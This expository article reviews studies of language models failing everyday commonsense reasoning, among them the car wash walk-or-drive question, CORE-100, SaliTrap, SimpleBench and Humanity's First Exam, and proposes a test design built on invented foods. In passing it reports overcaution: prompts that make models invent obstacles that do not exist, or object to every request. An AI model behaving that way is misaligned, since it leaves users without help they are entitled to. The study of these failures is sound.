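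Deciding whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash takes both plausible and temporal reasoning. People walk short distances by default. But "the car is at home" is a fluent (a fact that can change over time), and it stays true if the person walks. The car has to be at the car wash to be washed, so the default should not apply.

### Walk or drive

The company Opper AI put the question to 53 models soon afterwards and found only five that answered correctly every time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, report that result and then examine the error more closely. Their first experiment used seven models that anyone can download, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from OpenAI. With such models, a researcher can read the probability of each answer directly. Li and colleagues scored each prompt like this:

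s = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

The test used six phrasings for each of three errands: washing the car 100 metres away, filling the tank 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre 80 metres away. "Drive" counted as the correct answer for all three, and a positive score means the model prefers walking. Six of the seven models preferred walking on every car wash phrasing, and together they got only 9 of their 108 prompts right. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right.

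The tyre errand is a doubtful test, because driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues list it as an example of ignoring a precondition. Without that errand, the six models score lower, with 3 right answers out of 72.

Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and compared the car wash with a trip for coffee. Whether to walk or drive for coffee depends on how far away the shop is, but driving to the car wash is right at every distance. The table shows the probability of "walk" for four of the models, converted from their scores by treating "walk" and "drive" as the only options.

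| Model | Walks 10 m for coffee | Walks 10 m to the car wash | Distance at which it first prefers driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Over 99.9% | 99% | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99% | 94% | 3 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.8% | 92% | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 11% | 10 m |

If a model treated the car's presence as a strict requirement, its car wash score would stay below zero at every distance. In all seven models, the score instead fell with distance along much the same S-shaped curve as the coffee score, only lower by a roughly constant amount:

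s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

For Qwen3.5-27B, δ is about −2.4, so needing the car divides the odds of walking by about 11. But at 10 metres the model's odds of walking for coffee are over 400 to 1, so it still strongly favours walking when it needs the car. The need for the car also shifts GPT-OSS-120B's answer without deciding it, and that model gets the question right mainly because its initial preference for walking is weak.

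These scores measure how well the models answered without first writing out any reasoning. They come from seven models, none of which is among the leading models of 2026.

Critics of the car wash question point out that many people polled about it also said "walk". Some of them probably answered too fast. Others may have assumed that nobody would ask whether to take the car to a car wash, and looked for a more sensible question. So a wrong answer does not show that a machine lacks something that every person has. The question may also be less clear than it looks. When Li and colleagues had people vet their next set of questions, a version of the car wash scenario failed, was rewritten, and failed again. Li and colleagues do not say which criteria it failed.

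### Asking the question both ways

A model that answers "drive" may have realised that the car has to come along, or it may recommend driving whenever someone asks. To separate these cases, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday scenarios in two main versions. One version has an unstated requirement, which a tiny edit removes in the other. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" changes the better choice, because a couch is too heavy to carry on foot and a lamp is not. They kept a scenario only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the right choice in each version and it passed several other checks.

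Ten models answered each question seven times. A model's *selectivity* is the share of its answers that respect the requirement when it applies, minus the share that respect it when it does not apply. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

| | Respects the requirement when it applies | Respects it when it does not apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
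| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models applied an absent requirement more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real requirement, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it mostly chose as if the requirement still held after the edit had removed it. It ranked fourth when tested on both versions of each question, but would have ranked first on the first version alone. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep.

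Some models still made the car wash error. In the 16 scenarios where something has to be physically present, GPT-5.4 made the right choice 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models recommended driving in 46% of answers on average. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the right choice every time in all 16 scenarios, so these two had stopped making this mistake by July 2026.

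Prompting models to think harder did not fix the problem. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, including one that asks the model to list the conditions for reaching its goal. Only one of the twelve prompt-model combinations reliably raised selectivity, by 0.04. For GPT-5.4, listing the conditions mostly made it apply requirements that were not there.

*BrainBench*, a set of 100 brainteasers that Yuzhe Tang published in 2026, poses each question by itself, as Li and colleagues note, so a model that suspects a trick everywhere could do well on it. Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues varied their questions differently in 2024. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is a sister too. Most leading models of the time usually got such questions wrong, and the better ones' success rates changed greatly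 when only the numbers changed. The problem takes one short deduction about a family, like Davis's riddle about "my father's son", so it tests whether a model applies a rule consistently, not whether it can combine several kinds of reasoning.

### Impossible errands

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a much larger test, SaliTrap. Each of its 1,145 items asks for help with something impossible and includes numbers that invite a calculation. In one, a worker must move 300 kilograms of sand using an open funnel. The item gives the distance, the worker's step rate, the load per trip and the fee per trip, and asks how many trips the job needs and what they cost. The job is impossible because the sand would run out of the funnel. In another, a student plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise their score on an exam whose results came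 out the day before yesterday.

A model passes if it points out that the task is impossible and does not go on to plan or calculate. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve models, passing 54.8% of the items. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, and eight models passed fewer than 30%. More models failed the items that contained more numbers.

Models often recognised the problem but still failed the item. GLM-5.1 missed the impossibility in 28.6% of items, the lowest share of any model, but passed only 27.1%. In 44% of items, it recognised the problem and carried out the request anyway. GPT-5-mini showed the same gap between noticing and acting in the tests of withdrawn conclusions.

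Wu and colleagues tested whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to use it. They took the cases in which four of the models had recognised a problem but complied anyway, removed the story and the numbers, and asked directly whether the impossible thing was possible. The models then gave a good answer in 90% to 97% of cases, so much of the knowledge was available. But the test covered only cases in which the model had already shown some awareness of the problem, so the result is weak evidence about the items where a model noticed nothing. With a direct question, the model also no longer has to identify the funnel as the possible problem, which is the hardest part of the task.

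The scores are a poor guide to how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, for several reasons:

- Wu and colleagues kept an item only if a strong model failed it. They used four models for this screening, and all four are among the twelve that they later tested.
- Claude Opus 4.7, the model with the best score, also wrote, rewrote and judged items while they were building the test.
- A model that explains at once that the funnel will not hold sand, and then works out the number of trips in case the user finds a bucket, fails the item.
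- Each answer receives exactly one label, but the rates in the paper imply a total of about 111% for Claude Opus 4.7. The percentages are therefore only approximate.

SaliTrap also has no possible errands to compare with the impossible ones, so a model that objected to every request would get a perfect score. This matters most for the remedy that Wu and colleagues propose, which is to tell models to check first whether a task is feasible. The instruction raised GLM-5.1's pass rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. But Li and colleagues found that similar prompts can make models report obstacles that do not exist. Without matched errands that are possible, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better judgement and how much from a greater tendency to object.

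### The leading models in late 2026

Neither study included Claude Fable or GPT-6, so the best evidence on the newest models comes from two broader tests.

SimpleBench contains multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, as well as trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, each model answers 213 questions five times, with six options per question. The standard prompt includes an instruction to pick "the most realistic answer", which hints that the obvious calculation may be a distraction.

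Scores have risen quickly. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, scored 41.7% on an early version of SimpleBench. Claude Fable reached 81.9% in June 2026, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.6%, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Nine people had averaged 83.7%, and the SimpleBench team wrote that people still beat every model it had tested. But by 8 September, Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026).

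The human score is a rough estimate because it comes from only 225 answers, 25 from each of nine people. Even if those answers were independent, chance could easily move the average by about five percentage points in either direction. The leading models now score about as well as these nine people on the test, and the sample is too small to say whether models or people are better.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected 544 elementary questions in families of four close variants. Many are about pictures, such as how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them. The researchers measured how often a model is right on a single try, and how often it stays right across repeated tries and all four variants.

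The top five of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on single tries. When every variant and every repeat had to be right, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest of these scores, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. These five models solved every family at least once, so they could do the tasks but did not do them every time.

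This is good evidence of how reliable the models are, but weak evidence of how well they combine kinds of reasoning. Kelly and colleagues required each original question to test a single skill, so that a wrong answer would show which skill had failed. Only four of the 136 families concern commonsense and physical reasoning, and two concern causes and hypothetical events. The paper's table of skills lists analogical reasoning but has no questions for it. Failures of visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

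### How small errors compound

Suppose an everyday question requires three steps. A model has to work out how long something took, apply a default and compare the situation with a similar one. Suppose also that it gets each step right 97% of the time, about the rate of the best models on single tries in Humanity's First Exam. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all three steps right is:

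0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.913

If a question requires three correct steps and errors are independent, an error rate of 3% per step becomes almost 9% for the whole question. A model with 90% accuracy per step would answer only 73% of such questions correctly, and one with 99% accuracy per step would answer 97% correctly.

However, errors on different steps may not be independent. If a model gets 97% on each of three steps and all its errors fall on the same difficult questions, it also gets 97% of whole questions right. If no two errors fall on the same question, it gets 91%. Multiplying the three success rates also gives about 91%, so the product is close to the worst case if the model keeps these rates when it combines the steps. Errors tend to cluster, as those about pictures did in the exam, so multiplication will often underestimate the model's performance.

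Some errors also do no harm. A cook who works out that the milk stood out for nine hours instead of ten still throws it away. The cook can notice and correct other errors, such as a subtraction that gives a hundred hours when the milk had not been in the house that long. A model that uses each result to check the others can therefore score higher than the product of its accuracies on the separate steps.

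Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can also greatly overestimate success on the combined question, because a step that is easy alone may be hard when combined with others. Almost any language model can explain that a car has to be at the car wash to get washed and that 50 metres is a short walk. If these were independent steps with success rates near 100%, a question combining them would be almost as easy. But in July 2026, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in fewer than half of its answers to questions of this type. The multiplication leaves out the chance that a model omits a step or gives it too little weight.

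### Whether the tests measure combination

Each test captures part of what combining kinds of reasoning involves.

| Test | What it shows about combination | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Car wash and CORE-100 | Whether an unstated requirement can override a tempting default | Separate scores for each kind of reasoning, and analogy |
| SaliTrap | Whether a model stops calculating when the task makes no sense | Possible errands for comparison, and analogy |
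| SimpleBench | How models do on questions that mix space, time and social sense | Any way to tell which part of a mixed question went wrong |
| Humanity's First Exam | How reliably models perform single skills | Questions that need several skills |

CORE-100 comes closest, because its paired versions test whether a model changes its answer when one consideration should change it, but it does not show why a model fails. When GPT-5.4 recommends walking to the tyre shop, the answer alone does not show whether the model ignored the fact that walking leaves the car at home, held too firmly to the default of walking short distances, or handled both correctly but combined them badly.

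Tests of each kind of reasoning on its own also do not show how well models combine them. The results for Allen's relations, default rules and scrambled alphabets come from different questions, models and scoring methods. Researchers would need to test the same model on the same material, with each kind of reasoning alone and with all three together, to find out whether it does worse when combining them.

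### A test that would separate the parts

A researcher could get those results by writing several versions of one story and asking the same question about each. Each version either states the result of a given kind of reasoning or leaves the model to work it out.

This example uses invented foods so that a model cannot recall how long they keep. A cook finds a jar of dorra, a bean paste, on the counter at 18:00 and wonders whether it has gone bad.

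| Kind of reasoning | Result stated outright | Result left to the model | Edit that reverses the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The jar has been in the warm kitchen for ten hours. | The cook took the jar out of the refrigerator during the eight o'clock morning news, and nobody else has been home. | She took it out during the five o'clock afternoon news. |
| Analogical | Open dorra goes bad after about five hours in a warm room. | An open jar of pell, another paste of fermented beans, went bad here after five hours. Velm, which looks just like dorra but is mostly sugar, lasted a month. | The pell lasted a month and the velm five hours. |
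| Plausible | Nothing about this jar makes it keep longer than usual. | The factory sealed the jar so that it keeps for a year, and the cook had some on toast yesterday. | The cook has not opened it yet. |

The dorra has probably gone bad, but each of the three edits changes the answer to "probably still good". For the temporal step, the model has to subtract and assume that the jar stayed where it was. For the analogical step, it has to compare dorra with pell, which spoils for the same reason, and not with velm, which only looks similar. For the plausible step, it has to recognize that sealing is an exception to the usual rule and that opening the jar cancels the exception.

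The text can either state each of three results or leave it for the model to work out, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. The version that states all three tests only whether the model can read the story and compare two numbers. Three versions test one kind of reasoning each, three test a pair, and one tests all three together. Every version comes with its three edited copies, and a model passes only if it answers all four correctly, so a model that always answers "gone bad" never passes, and one that guesses at random passes about 6% of the time.

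Because the content stays the same, the researcher can compare results story by story without assuming that errors are independent. Suppose a model passes all three single-kind versions of 900 out of 1,000 stories. If it also passes the full version of 880 of those, combining the three kinds causes few failures. If it passes only 600, then in 300 stories it handled each kind alone but failed to combine them. The versions that combine two kinds would show which combinations cause failures. A model might, for instance, handle time together with defaults but fail whenever it needs the hours from one step to decide which remembered food is comparable.

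Several controls would make the comparison fair. The full version is longer, so the shorter versions need extra sentences that don't affect the answer, as in a control condition that Li and colleagues used. Each model should answer several times, because a model that is right 97% of the time will sometimes fail by chance. People should answer too, and each person should see only one version of a story, because the full version reveals what the others leave out.

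Stating a result also signals that the result matters. A model may therefore fail the full version because it never considered whether the jar was sealed, as in the car wash error, or because it considered everything and weighed it badly. To separate these causes, the researcher can give the model the full story in new conversations and ask one direct question in each: how long the jar was out, how long dorra keeps, and whether the seal still protects it. If the model answers all three correctly but gets the main question wrong, it can work out the parts when prompted but does not combine them unprompted. Any written reasoning may show which part was missing, though it may not be what produced the answer.

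Integration also means that one kind of reasoning can correct another. The eight versions do not test this because nothing in them conflicts. A second set of stories could test it by including misleading evidence. For example, a housemate remembers seeing this jar on the counter last Tuesday, but the receipt shows that the cook bought it two days later. A good reasoner uses the dates to reject the memory. A model that accepts the housemate's account has made a plausible inference but failed to check it against the timeline.

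The work involved may explain why such tests are rare. With eight versions and four copies of each, every scenario needs 32 short texts, so a hundred scenarios need 3,200. If five people judged each text, that would take 16,000 judgements. Li and colleagues had to start with 141 candidate scenarios to end up with 100, and their scenarios had only four conditions each. Researchers would also have to keep most of the stories private or write new ones regularly. The car wash question spread widely on social media within days, and a model that now answers "drive" may have learned the answer from the jokes about it.
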